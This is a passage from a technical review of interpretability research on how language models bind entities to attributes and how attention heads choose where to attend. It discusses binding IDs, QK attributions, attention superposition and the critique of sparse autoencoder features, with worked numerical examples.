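| Equal chance for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

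An exact order ID alone thus predicted the answers slightly worse, on average, than assuming that every group was equally likely. As more filler sentences between the groups made the text longer, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise for early groups.

The lexical mechanism suits the defender best. It depends on ordinary content, such as "Ann" copied to the position of "ale", which a list of features by position could show. The reflexive pointer is harder for the defender to explain. Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the prompt from which they took the vector so that its answer was "cod", a food the original prompt did not mention. Moving the vector at the layer just before retrieval no longer produced that prompt's answer, but moving it one layer later made the model output "cod". The earlier vector therefore contained a way of finding the word, not the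 word itself. Labelling that vector "cod" because it appeared whenever the answer was cod would misdescribe what it does.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced the whole vector at the last token, so their experiments don't show whether each mechanism has its own direction in that vector. The mechanisms may use different attention heads. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) proves that one head can't select by position alone and by content alone on the same input unless it attends equally to everything.

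### IDs in networks trained from scratch

We can't tell from pretrained models what leads a network to develop IDs. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", which the network should complete with "tall". The names and attributes were arbitrary tokens, re-paired for each sequence.

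Li and Webb calculated a mean vector at the last position for questions about the first pair, and another for questions about the second. They then subtracted one mean from the network's activations and added the other. If the network uses an ID that is independent of the name, it should now give the other pair's attribute. They estimated the means on half of the names and tested the swap on the other half, so directions specific to the training names would have failed the test.

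The swap changed the answer as predicted in 100% of cases for a transformer trained on varied data. The rate fell to 44% when each token appeared in training only as a name or only as an attribute. It was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens, but at or near 100% with every larger vocabulary Li and Webb tried. They conclude that varied data drives the emergence of IDs. A network that sees few combinations can succeed with rules tied to particular tokens.

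High accuracy doesn't show which solution a network has learned. On a related task, Li and Webb trained transformers to continue patterns such as ABA and ABB. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the networks solved new examples, but a similar swap changed only 5% of their answers. The swap became effective only after much longer training.

A network without attention, which received the whole sequence as one long vector, also reached 100% on the binding task. This makes the result harder to interpret, because the sequence always has the same layout. If the question is about the first pair, the answer is always the second token, so a network that has identified the pair could find the answer without comparing any tags. The swap changes only the last position, so it doesn't test whether the attributes have matching IDs. In this setting the mean vector can have a fixed meaning by itself, as the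 defender would like, but a language model's inputs don't reliably have such a regular layout.

### What an explanation with IDs must contain

With binding IDs, an explanation of how the model represents that Alice lives in Paris says that

there are positions i and j such that "Alice" is active at i, "Paris" is active at j, and A_id t_i ≈ A_id t_j.

For the red square, two features only had to be active at the same position. Here the last condition compares the IDs at two positions, which no single active feature can express. The defender can try to replace the comparison with a list of alternatives, such as both positions having ID 0 or both having ID 1. This works if the model has a small, stable set of IDs, and the transfer between tasks suggests that it does for short lists. With 20 groups, order information in the middle of the list is too blurred to separate neatly into 20 items. So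 the claim that an ID is just another feature is most convincing for a handful of facts, and even then the explanation needs a rule that positions with equal IDs form a pair.

*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports a subspace that keeps its overall structure when the text is shuffled. Even then, edits in this subspace change the model's answers. The paper proposes using the subspace to monitor bindings. For example, a monitor could check whether the model has linked a CEO to "female", as the text implies, or to "male", as a stereotype would suggest.

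A shared ID doesn't show how two things are related. If "dog" and "man" have the same ID because they belong to the same event, the ID doesn't show which one bit the other, so the model also needs to represent their roles. This problem doesn't arise with names and cities because a person can live in a city but not the other way round.

Roles and IDs could complement each other. In "the dog bit the man and the cat chased the mouse", role-specific features mark the dog and the cat as agents but leave four possible readings. If the dog, the biting and the man shared one ID and the cat, the chasing and the mouse shared another, only the correct reading would remain. The experiments on names, boxes and drinks don't test this combination. The closest case comes from Prakash and colleagues' stories. When the text says that Bob can see what Carla does but she can't see what he does, the model forms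 another ID from the order IDs of the observer and the observed, and uses it to retrieve what Bob would know about Carla's actions.

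## Can features explain why attention links one position to another?

A name, a role or a binding ID can link two positions only if some attention head responds to it. A feature-based explanation should identify which features made the head attend where it did. The best-developed method for tracing how features influence one another originally did not include this step.

### Graphs with frozen attention

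In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution graphs, which show how the features active on one prompt influence later features and the model's next word. To build a graph, they first replace the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the layers that process each position separately, with a transcoder. A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input using a few active latents, which this paper and the later work on attention call features. Their largest transcoder for Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

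They then freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values these had on the prompt. This makes the influence of one feature on another linear, and the edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

a_s w_(s→t)

where a_s is the source's strength and w_(s→t) adds up every path from s to t. The edges into a feature add up exactly to the input that determines its activity.

An attribution graph shows what information attention moved, but not why attention moved it from that particular position. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has a direct edge from the earlier "Sally" to this prediction but doesn't explain why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that on many prompts this gap makes their graphs "essentially useless".

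A question about Alice would probably be one of those prompts. "Paris" would influence the answer in one graph, and "London" would in the graph for the swapped text. But "Alice" might not appear as an important cause in either graph, because the name in the question mainly affects where a head attends. Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar example, in which the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". "National" has little influence in the graph, and they suspect that it mainly affects the attention pattern.

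*DifFRACT* (2026), a newer paper that traces circuits in an image generator, also treats attention as constant and leaves explaining it to future work.

### Expanding the score

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed the gap with QK attributions. Let x_q be the vector at the position that receives information (the query side) and x_k the vector at a position it could come from (the key side). Before normalisation, the head's score for this pair of positions is

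x_q^T W_QK x_k, where W_QK = W_Q^T W_K

The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each vector while the other stays fixed. If we write both vectors as sums, we can therefore multiply out the score. A sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream provides the sums:

x_q = Σ_i a_i u_i + β + ε_q

x_k = Σ_j b_j v_j + β + ε_k

Here u_i and v_j are the directions of the features active at the two positions, and a_i and b_j are their strengths. β is the autoencoder's bias, and each ε is the part of the vector that it fails to reconstruct. Multiplying out gives

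score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (u_i^T W_QK v_j) + terms that contain β or ε

Each term in the double sum belongs to a pair of features, one from each position. A positive term raises the attention score and a negative term lowers it. The method needs some adjustment for normalisation layers and for positional encodings that act inside attention.

Suppose a text says Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in London, and a question asks where Alice lives. Earlier heads have copied each resident's name and the relation "lives in" to the position of that resident's city. The features for "Alice" and "lives in" are active at the end of the question. Let every active feature have strength 1, and let W_QK give a weight of 4 to each pair of matching features and 0 to every other pair.

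| Match | Score at Paris | Score at London |
|---|---|---|
| "Alice" with "Alice" | 4 | 0 |
| "lives in" with "lives in" | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 4 |

The softmax function turns scores into attention weights by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. If only the two cities compete, Paris receives

e^8 / (e^8 + e^4) ≈ 0.98

of the attention. If the text swaps the cities, "Alice" is active at London's position instead, and London receives 0.98. The head's weights are the same for both texts, but different pairs of features match.

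This explanation assumes that "Alice" is already active at Paris's position. An earlier head must have copied it there, so a complete explanation would also need QK attributions for that head.

If each position has a hundred active features, roughly the number in Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of positions. Kamath and colleagues sort the feature pairs by size and inspect the largest.

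Kamath and colleagues also need to know which heads matter. For each edge in a graph, they calculate a "head loading", which is how much of the edge's influence passes through a given head. This is difficult when the edge connects features several layers apart. If each layer has ten heads and a path can also skip them, there are 11^5, or about 160,000, ways to cross five layers. They avoid the problem by placing a sparse autoencoder at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one. But influences through MLPs are then no longer linear and may hold only near the particular prompt.

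### Aunt Sally

The first case study reuses the Aunt Sally prompt. The heads that carried "Sally" to the second "Aunt" attended to names in general and, separately, to the names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as coming after "Aunt". The attention scores of these earlier heads came mainly from a "first name" feature on the query side and a feature for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side.

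To test this account, the researchers selected the heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of all heads. They removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" only from the calculation of these heads' attention scores, so the heads could still copy "Sally" if they attended to it. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally", which shows that the features affected the answer by changing where the heads attended.

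A similar prompt mentions Aunt Mary Sue and later ends with "Aunt Mary", which Haiku continues with "Sue". The "Mary" feature on the query side interacts with the "token after 'Mary'" feature on the key side. Separately, the features for names of aunts and uncles interact with each other. The two kinds of feature don't interact strongly, so the attention score depends on at least two independent matches.

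Unlike the match on "Mary", the match on aunts and uncles is not specific enough to pick out one person. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and Aunt Ruth, both names fit, and the model needs something else to choose between them, such as which name came last. Kamath and colleagues left the role of position to future work.

### Choosing an option

The next prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". A frozen graph traces this answer to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model chose B.

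QK attributions revealed "correct answer" features on the key side. These interacted with features for answering a multiple-choice question and with the bias term on the query side. The bias term made the heads generally tend to attend to correct answers, and this tendency became stronger when the prompt called for one. The researchers then weakened the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to option A or C, which changed the model's answer.

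The "correct answer" features seemed to come partly from features for 1945 as the end of the war, but error terms hid the contributions from other positions. The case study also does not show how the model ties the letter B to 1945, though Ameisen and colleagues had suggested that a binding ID might group the two.

### Bananas and yellow

Haiku says "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Both answers depended on similar, fairly generic features at "banana", and the differences between those features didn't explain why the answers differed. But different attention heads carried the features forward in the two cases.

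| Heads | "banana" with "yellow" | "banana" with "red" | Feature that the heads produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordance heads | Raises the score | Lowers the score | "plausible properties of things" |
| Discordance heads | Lowers the score | Raises the score | "discordant statements" |

On the prompt about yellow, the researchers strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" feature on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Changing "No" to "Yes" required a stronger intervention. These heads also helped check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

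Kamath and colleagues expected the model to first derive that bananas are yellow and then compare this with the colour in the question. They found no clear evidence of the first step. The attention heads seem to compare "banana" with the colour directly.

This case is the clearest example of what pairs of features can explain. The interaction between the features at "banana" and the colour word showed whether the colour was right, which the features alone did not. The heads then recorded the result as a new feature, such as "plausible properties of things". That feature does not identify the fruit or the colour, so a reader who saw only it could not tell which property was plausible.

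This example does not involve binding in context, however. The model can learn in training that bananas are yellow and store this in W_QK, but fixed weights cannot record that Alice lives in Paris in one text and London in the next. To link Alice to the right city, the two positions must contain something the head can match, such as a copied name or a binding ID. Kamath and colleagues list entity binding as future work.

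### Competition between positions

QK attributions explain the score at one position, but attention also depends on the scores at other positions. In the toy example, "lives in" adds 4 to Paris's score, as much as "Alice" does. But it also adds 4 to London's, so removing it from the question would leave Paris's share of attention at 0.98. A ranked list of attributions for Paris would give the two matches equal importance, even though only "Alice" raises Paris's score above London's.

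Now suppose the text adds that Alice works in Rome. Rome also matches "Alice", so the "lives in" match becomes essential for distinguishing Paris from Rome. With both matches, Paris receives about 0.96 of the attention. Without "lives in", Paris and Rome each receive just under half. The importance of a pair of features therefore depends on what else is in the text.

Kamath and colleagues can calculate positive and negative attributions at every position, but they have no automatic way to find the competing positions that matter. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) still have this problem with *HeadVis*, an interactive tool for studying attention heads. So far they have studied one pair of positions at a time, which they note would miss a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B".

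Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, take competition into account from the start. They split W_QK by singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W_QK = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_k^T

Each part pairs one query-side direction with one key-side direction. A signal, or candidate cause, is what one earlier component of the model writes along one of these directions. The method ranks signals by their effect on the attention weight after softmax, then removes the highest-ranked ones until the weight falls below a threshold.

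On the indirect-object task in Gemma-2 2B, the resulting circuits averaged 215 connections, compared with 7,086 for the earlier method in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025). The earlier method used scores before softmax, which don't reflect competition between positions. But it also defined candidates less precisely, so accounting for competition may explain only part of the reduction.

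These signals don't always correspond to features that people can name. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal, then tested whether the description fitted text that activated the signal better than it fitted random text. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the descriptions passed, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The circuits in GPT-2 also depended strongly on the order of the two names, and heads received different signals for different orders. Models can thus treat the same role differently depending on the wording.

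### Errors and crowded heads

Reconstruction errors affect QK attributions on both the query side and the key side. If an autoencoder's features supplied exactly 80% of each vector, pairs of features would explain only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the attention score. The rest would involve an error term on at least one side. Real errors aren't so uniform, and a small error can matter a lot if it lies in a direction the head reads.

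Isolating the right heads can also be difficult. Kamath and colleagues had to edit many heads at once, perhaps because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention of the heads they weren't editing, they needed fewer than half as many edits.

A single attention behaviour might also be spread across several heads, which is called attention superposition. In *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 update on preliminary work, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for this with multi-token transcoders. Each item in these transcoders detects something at one position, moves it with a learned mixture of a layer's attention patterns, and writes the result at another position. When the researchers restricted each item to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active items to reach the same accuracy.

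They treat this as moderate evidence that attention features are spread across heads, but as of 2026, Luger and colleagues had no confirmed example in a real language model. Multi-token transcoders also can't explain why a head attends where it does, because they take their attention patterns from the original model. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead replace an attention layer with thousands of sparsely active heads that compute their own attention patterns. Each replacement head writes in only one direction, but Luger and colleagues point out that its rule for where to attend can still be complex.

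We can also train the model itself to use fewer attention connections. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, reduced the active connections between positions to 0.22% in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo-7B, with only a small loss in next-word prediction. Fewer heads then carried each influence between features, which made attributions easier to trace. The resulting explanation applies to the retrained model, though, and the original may have worked differently.

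### One direction on each side

A simple unit for explaining attention would have one direction on the query side and one on the key side. Its contribution to the score would be

(r · x_q)(s · x_k)

which is large when both directions are strongly active. This is a rank-one QK feature. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild heads' attention patterns from such features with a method they call QK diagonalization. The method learns separate query-side and key-side dictionaries and lets each query item interact only with the key item of the same number.

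Jermyn and colleagues found it hard to reproduce attention patterns accurately without using too many features at once. In almost every version of the experiment, about 1,000 features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many others were available. These were induction features, such as one for continuing repeated surnames and another for syllables that start with C or K. Jermyn and colleagues note that their training setup could be the cause but suspect that rank-one features are too simple.

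A rule for matching names helps to show why. Suppose that a head gives a score of 4 when the names on the two sides are the same and 0 when they differ. For three names, the scores are:

| | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Carol | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A rank-one feature can produce only a table in which each entry is the product of one number assigned to its row and one assigned to its column. Exactly reproducing a table that shows which of three names match takes three such features, and the same table for n names takes n. The single rule "the names match" therefore becomes a list of n separate facts, one for each name. Binding IDs raise the same difficulty, because the rule depends on two IDs being equal, whatever their value.

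### Finding a subspace for binding

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for larger units. The paper's authors include Wattenberg and Viégas. Their method compares a query vector q with two key vectors. One key, k⁺, matches the query in some chosen respect, while the other, k⁻, does not. Everything else stays the same. Averaging over many examples gives

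ΔC = E[q k⁺^T] − E[q k⁻^T]

For a small example, let the query be (s, t), where s and t are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1. The matching key is (s, w) and the other key is (−s, w), where w is another independent choice of 1 or −1. Then

E[q k⁺^T] = [1 0; 0 0]

E[q k⁻^T] = [−1 0; 0 0]

ΔC = [2 0; 0 0]

A semicolon separates the rows of each matrix. Only the first coordinate remains, because the keys differ systematically only in that coordinate. Even if the second coordinates of query and key were correlated, the correlation would be the same in both averages and would cancel.

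In a real head, ΔC is a larger matrix, and its singular value decomposition gives one set of directions for queries and another for keys. Lee and colleagues keep enough directions to account for 99% of the matrix's squared size. They first tested the method on small attention heads trained to match two hidden variables. It found the correct number of dimensions when the head had enough dimensions to represent both variables separately. When the head had to compress them into shared dimensions, the method no longer separated them cleanly.

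They then applied it to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. The prompts listed nine objects in nine boxes, with statements such as "the jam is in box Z", and asked which box held one of the objects. The researchers selected heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time; random guessing would be right about 11% of the time. Nine heads in Llama met this threshold.

To find a subspace for order, they took the box whose place in the list matched that of the object in the question and compared it with the other boxes. To find one for the object's identity, they compared each prompt with a copy in which a different object, such as a pen, replaced the jam throughout, while the box kept its letter and place in the list.

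Across 3,000 prompts, the order subspace usually had two or three dimensions and the identity subspace nine or ten. These numbers levelled off as the researchers included more objects, so the heads don't seem to use a new dimension for each object. In both subspaces, queries and keys formed matching clusters.

The causal test used 1,000 further prompts. The researchers exchanged part of the correct box's key vector with the same part of another box's key vector. If the columns of V are the key-side directions of the subspace, the new vector for the correct box is

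k_new = k_correct + V V^T (k_other − k_correct)

so that only the component inside the subspace changes. Exchanging either subspace moved some of the attention to the other box, and exchanging both moved most of it. Random subspaces of the same sizes had almost no effect. The order subspace also worked for objects that the researchers hadn't used to find it.

This is direct evidence that the heads use order and identity in determining where to attend. But the experiment measured attention rather than the models' answers, so it doesn't show how reliably the exchange would change those answers. Part of the score also remained unexplained. In one example, identity contributed more than order, but Lee and colleagues caution that this may be because the identity subspace has more dimensions.

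Researchers can use the method to find only what they already know to look for, because they have to choose the matching and non-matching keys in advance. QK attributions start from a dictionary learned without such choices. Lee and colleagues also point out that the property a researcher defines may not be a unit that the model uses.

### What a pair or a subspace adds

Explaining attention with a pair of features still uses the dictionary, but adds a number from the model's weights. For Alice and Paris, the explanation is that "Alice" is active both at the end of the question and at Paris's position, and W_QK gives the pair a large positive weight. Even if the model represents the Alice in the question and the Alice who lives in Paris along different directions, a large weight shows that the head matches them, which a shared label cannot show.

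But a list of such pairs can make one general function look like many. Luger and colleagues examined one of the heads that chose the answer in the multiple-choice example. None of its strongest examples on ordinary text involved multiple-choice questions. The head seemed to match content the model had marked as relevant with a point where the model was about to repeat it. Different features were active in a multiple-choice question, a sentiment classification and a dialogue. The key-side features had nearly orthogonal directions in the residual stream, but the head's key weights mapped them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general function.

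Pairs from individual prompts can also suggest the wrong rule. Haiku splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, and one head attends from the second token to the first. The attributions for single examples seemed consistent with a rule covering all of these years. But when Luger and colleagues tested each year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

A subspace can express a general rule more directly. Its coordinates can represent any place in the order, and the same comparison applies to objects that researchers never used to find the subspace. This suits binding better than a separate pair for every name or ID, but it is less like a list of active features. The head attends to box Z because the query's coordinates match those of the box's key. Listing both sets of coordinates would leave out this comparison, as it would with binding IDs.

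## Is relational structure in the circuits and not in the activations?

Feature pairs and shared subspaces describe what a model does with its activations, which a list of active features leaves out. A defender of feature-based interpretability can therefore give a general reply to the binding critique, that features were only ever meant as the nodes of a circuit and the relations lie in how the model computes and uses them. On this view, a list of features is like the parts list for a radio, which isn't meant to show how the parts are wired.

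The history of the field gives this reply some support. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) set out the circuits programme with separate claims about features and circuits. It called features the fundamental unit of neural networks and said that weights connect them into circuits, which researchers can also study rigorously. The article predates Wattenberg and Viégas's critique by four years, so it doesn't answer them, but it shows that the programme included circuits from the start.

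Some features also can be understood only as parts of a circuit. In the experiment with stories about drinks, the model used a marker for "the first drink" to retrieve the drink itself from another position. Someone who knew when the marker was active, but not what the model did with it, would not understand its purpose.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) builds this idea into its definition of a feature. Researchers usually identify a sparse autoencoder's feature with its dictionary direction. Liu and Deng use two vectors: one the autoencoder uses to detect the feature in the residual stream, and one it adds to the stream when the feature is active. They multiply these vectors by the model's own weights to find which input tokens activate the feature, which output tokens it promotes, and how it changes the queries and keys of the next attention layer. On this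 approach, two "dog" features have something in common if the model's weights act on them similarly, whatever labels researchers give them.

### Swapping the cities

We can test the reply by hand on Alice and Bob. Suppose a model reads one of three texts and then a question about where Alice lives. If each word and full stop is one token, the cities are at positions 4 and 9. One head copies each name to the position of that person's city, as in the earlier toy example. Another head then gives 0.98 of its attention to the city whose copied name matches the name in the question, and 0.02 to the other city.

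For a path through one head, the edge from a feature s at position j to a feature t at position i has the weight

a_s × A_ij × w_st

Here a_s is the strength of feature s, A_ij is the attention from position i to position j, and w_st is a fixed number from the head's OV circuit. Suppose every active feature has strength 1, and w_st is 5 when s is a city and t is the answer that names it.

| | Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London. | Alice lives in London. Bob lives in Paris. | Bob lives in London. Alice lives in Paris. |
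|---|---|---|---|
| City at position 4 | Paris | London | London |
| City at position 9 | London | Paris | Paris |
| Attention to position 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Attention to position 9 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Edge from "Paris" to the answer "Paris" | 4.9 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| Edge from "London" to the answer "London" | 0.1 | 4.9 | 0.1 |

All three texts activate the same features if we ignore positions. The edges are the same for the first and third texts, which state the same facts in a different order, and reversed for the second, as they should be. Neither the cities' positions nor the attention weights alone can separate the texts correctly, because the first two texts have the same attention weights and the last two have the same cities in the same places.

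This is a success for the defender, with two qualifications. The edges in the table don't include Alice, so a complete circuit would also need the QK attributions described in the previous section. The edges also lead to an answer, so they don't exist until the question is asked, and a monitor that checks what the model has understood before then can't use them. In this toy model, it could instead find a copy of "Alice" in the activations at the same position as "Paris" or "London".

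### What an arrow means

An edge shows that one feature influenced another. It doesn't by itself show that the model represents a relation between the things those features stand for, as Fodor and Pylyshyn warned about arrows in network diagrams. In most language models, information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so any edge between the two nouns runs from "dog" to "man" in both "the dog bit the man" and "the dog was bitten by the man". Its direction reflects word order rather than who bit whom.

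An edge can help produce the right answer about a role without carrying information about that role. Franco and colleagues found an example when they traced the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The model should continue the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to" with "Kelly". A late attention head attended to "Kelly" because of a signal that four earlier heads had written at Kelly's position. An automatic method described this signal as "second item in a parallel pair".

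This signal can't identify the recipient when the recipient's name comes first, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". On such prompts, the same late head relied on more general signals about parallel or repeated structure. The head's combined query-side signals differed so much between the two name orders that their cosine similarity was negative.

None of these descriptions mentions a recipient. The model seems to find the right name from the order and repetition of names, which is enough for this task. A researcher who labelled the edge "recipient" because it led to the recipient's name would be assigning it a role that the descriptions don't support. A language model wrote the descriptions, though, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive.

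A similar experiment gave mGPT, a multilingual model, prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The model used many of the same components across languages, but the signals between them were often specific to one language. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language.

A defender can answer that the model represents a relation through how it uses its state across many questions, not through any single edge. On this account, the model represents that Alice lives in Paris if the same internal state leads it to say "Paris" when asked where Alice lives and "Alice" when asked who lives in Paris. This is reasonable, but a graph for one prompt covers only one of these uses, so the defender needs a rule that holds across prompts to show that the model represents the relation.

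### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

The weights are the same for every prompt, so a fact stated in the prompt must change something the model computes from it. In the worked example, each edge is the product of a fixed number, 5, and two numbers that depend on the text.

The claim that binding is "in the circuits" is ambiguous, because "circuits" can mean the weights or the edges computed for one prompt. The weights do not contain the pairing of Alice and Paris, though they do contain the general procedure for using such pairings. The edges can contain the pairing, but they are partly made of activations.

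Facts learned in training, by contrast, can be stored in the weights. Elhage and colleagues showed this in their work on transformer circuits, using models with one attention layer and no MLPs. Each head in such a model can be written as two tables of token pairs, one for its QK circuit and one for its OV circuit. Together the tables give rules such as "Israel … K → nes", which helps the model complete "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament, even when the name isn't in the prompt.

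These tables have a binding problem of their own. Suppose that a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". It does so by letting "in" and "at" attend to "keep", which then promotes both "mind" and "bay". If each attention weight is 0.5 and "keep" promotes each word by 4, the head makes these changes:

| | "mind" | "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| After "keep … in" | +2 | +2 |
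| After "keep … at" | +2 | +2 |

The head therefore also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". No other choice of numbers avoids this, because each entry is the product of an attention weight and an effect of "keep", and both attention weights and both effects have to be positive. Elhage and colleagues call such errors "bugs" and report seeing them often. They don't connect these bugs with the binding critique, but the weights here fail in much the same way as a feature list. The weights link "keep" to two prepositions and two nouns without specifying which preposition goes with which noun. Other parts of a larger model could mask the error.

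### From circuits to general rules

A circuit explains little if it is as complicated as the model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table of how strongly one attention head promotes each output token, for each token it attends to, has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of one-layer models to understanding a giant linear regression from its weights. The algorithm is no longer mysterious, but nobody can keep all of it in mind.

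Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to find shorter descriptions. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every attention head in GPT-2 small and used existing autoencoders for the inputs. They then looked for rules that predict when each output feature is active. The simplest kind, a skip-gram rule, has the form

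[k] … [q] → u

It means that output feature u is active when q is active at the current position and k is active at an earlier one. For example, one feature in the first layer was active when "then" followed an earlier "If".

There are too many pairs of input features to check them all. For each output feature, the researchers took the 100 earlier features that promoted it most and, for each of these, the 100 current features that attended most to that earlier feature. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs either by their weights or by their estimated effect on a small set of training examples. A description is a list of the best pairs, and it predicts that the output feature is active if any pair on the list is present.

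Friedman and colleagues report that about 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of the features well. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules fitted them less closely. The test was also fairly easy, because the rules only had to separate the 100 text prefixes on which a feature was most active from 100 on which it was completely inactive. Ordinary text contains many weaker activations, which the rules might describe less well.

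Some behaviour required other kinds of rule, including absence rules, which say that a feature is active unless something else appears. One feature seemed to mark the end of web addresses, but an earlier "twitter" suppressed the feature by drawing attention away from the usual cue. To check such effects in the first layer, the researchers added one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of a text, and the feature's activity fell as they added more. They also found a few counting rules, including one for a feature that tended to be more active when "games" appeared several times. These rules are hard to discover from a list of the texts that activate a feature most, because such a list doesn't show what keeps the feature inactive.

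A skip-gram rule connects two positions and applies wherever they occur in the text, so it is more than a list of active features. But the method used to find these rules would probably miss the rule that links Alice to her city, because it assumes that the feature that attracts attention also promotes the output. In the worked example, the copied name attracts attention but "Paris" determines the answer. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that these can be different features and leave such rules to future work.

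*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) allows for this difference by describing a head as a set of channels. A channel passes information from one token to another when their vectors match a pair of directions in the head's QK matrix and the source token's vector also matches a direction in the head's OV matrix. For Alice, the QK condition could cover the matching names and the OV condition the city. One channel could cover many names if its directions responded to a shared property, such as order in the text.

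Liu and Deng's weight-based account covers how individual features direct attention, which is a different part of the problem. They studied autoencoders for two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. For every pair of features, they calculated the score a head in the next layer would give with one feature on the query side and the other on the key side. They call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten best matches would receive more than 95% of its attention. A feature is a key hub if the ten query features that attend to it most would give it, on average, more than 25% of their attention.

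They then removed such features while the models processed real text. For comparison, they paired each removal with that of a non-specialist feature of similar size that was active at the same position. In the 35 sets of up to 100 pairs, the median effect on the relevant attention was 43 to 2,161 times as large for query specialists as for the comparison features, and 9 to 37 times as large for key hubs. The weights therefore predicted quite reliably which features would redirect attention.

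This supports defining features partly by their use. Liu and Deng also tested whether each feature promoted a coherent group of words, such as "cold" and "frozen". By their thresholds, about a quarter of the features in each Gemma model did, on average. In most layers of these models, the other features interacted more strongly with attention. A catalogue limited to features with an obvious meaning would omit many that help determine where information goes.

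But these scores are the same for every prompt. They can show that a head matches "Alice" in a question with a copied "Alice" elsewhere, but not which city the copy is next to. The comparison also assumes that every feature in the dictionary appears alone at its own position and that all of them compete for attention at once. The removal experiments matter because no real text is like that.

Franco and colleagues, by contrast, start with a circuit for one prompt and then look for patterns across prompts. Their circuits can be very small. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits for choosing a pronoun of the right gender averaged eight components and seven connections. Most of the signals in their traces used a single direction of an attention head's QK matrix.

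To test how far the circuits generalise, they traced indirect-object prompts with two name orders and fifteen wordings, then grouped the circuits by shared connections. GPT-2 small's circuits formed two clear groups, one for each name order, so two circuits might summarise its behaviour fairly well. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller groups based on wording. Describing how Pythia finds the recipient would therefore take many more cases, though a person would describe the task with one rule. The traces also stop at MLPs, so they don't show why an MLP wrote a particular signal.

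### Same activations, different computations

Any mistake in the choice of features carries over to the circuits built from them. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, argues that such mistakes are likely. It distinguishes features of the activations, which describe statistical patterns in a layer's vectors, from features of the model, which the model's computations use. A sparse autoencoder is trained on one layer to find the first kind and may miss the second.

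A simplified version of one of the post's examples shows why. Suppose two models store a coloured shape as the same pair of numbers. x₁ is 1 for red and 0 for blue, and x₂ is 1 for a square and 0 for a circle. In one model, later neurons use x₁ and x₂ separately. In the other, a later neuron computes their AND, so it is active only for a red square. The first-layer activations are identical, so a method that uses only these activations has to give both models the same features, even though the models use colour and shape differently.

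The post also describes features that arise as by-products of a calculation. Suppose that ten neurons together approximate x², and the next layer uses only one weighted sum of their outputs. The neurons' activations can also vary in nine other directions that don't affect the next layer, and nothing makes an autoencoder favor the one direction that does. In a larger network, thousands of such calculations could overlap. The directions an autoencoder found might still look meaningful, because each would be active on related inputs, but their connections to the next layer would be hard to interpret.

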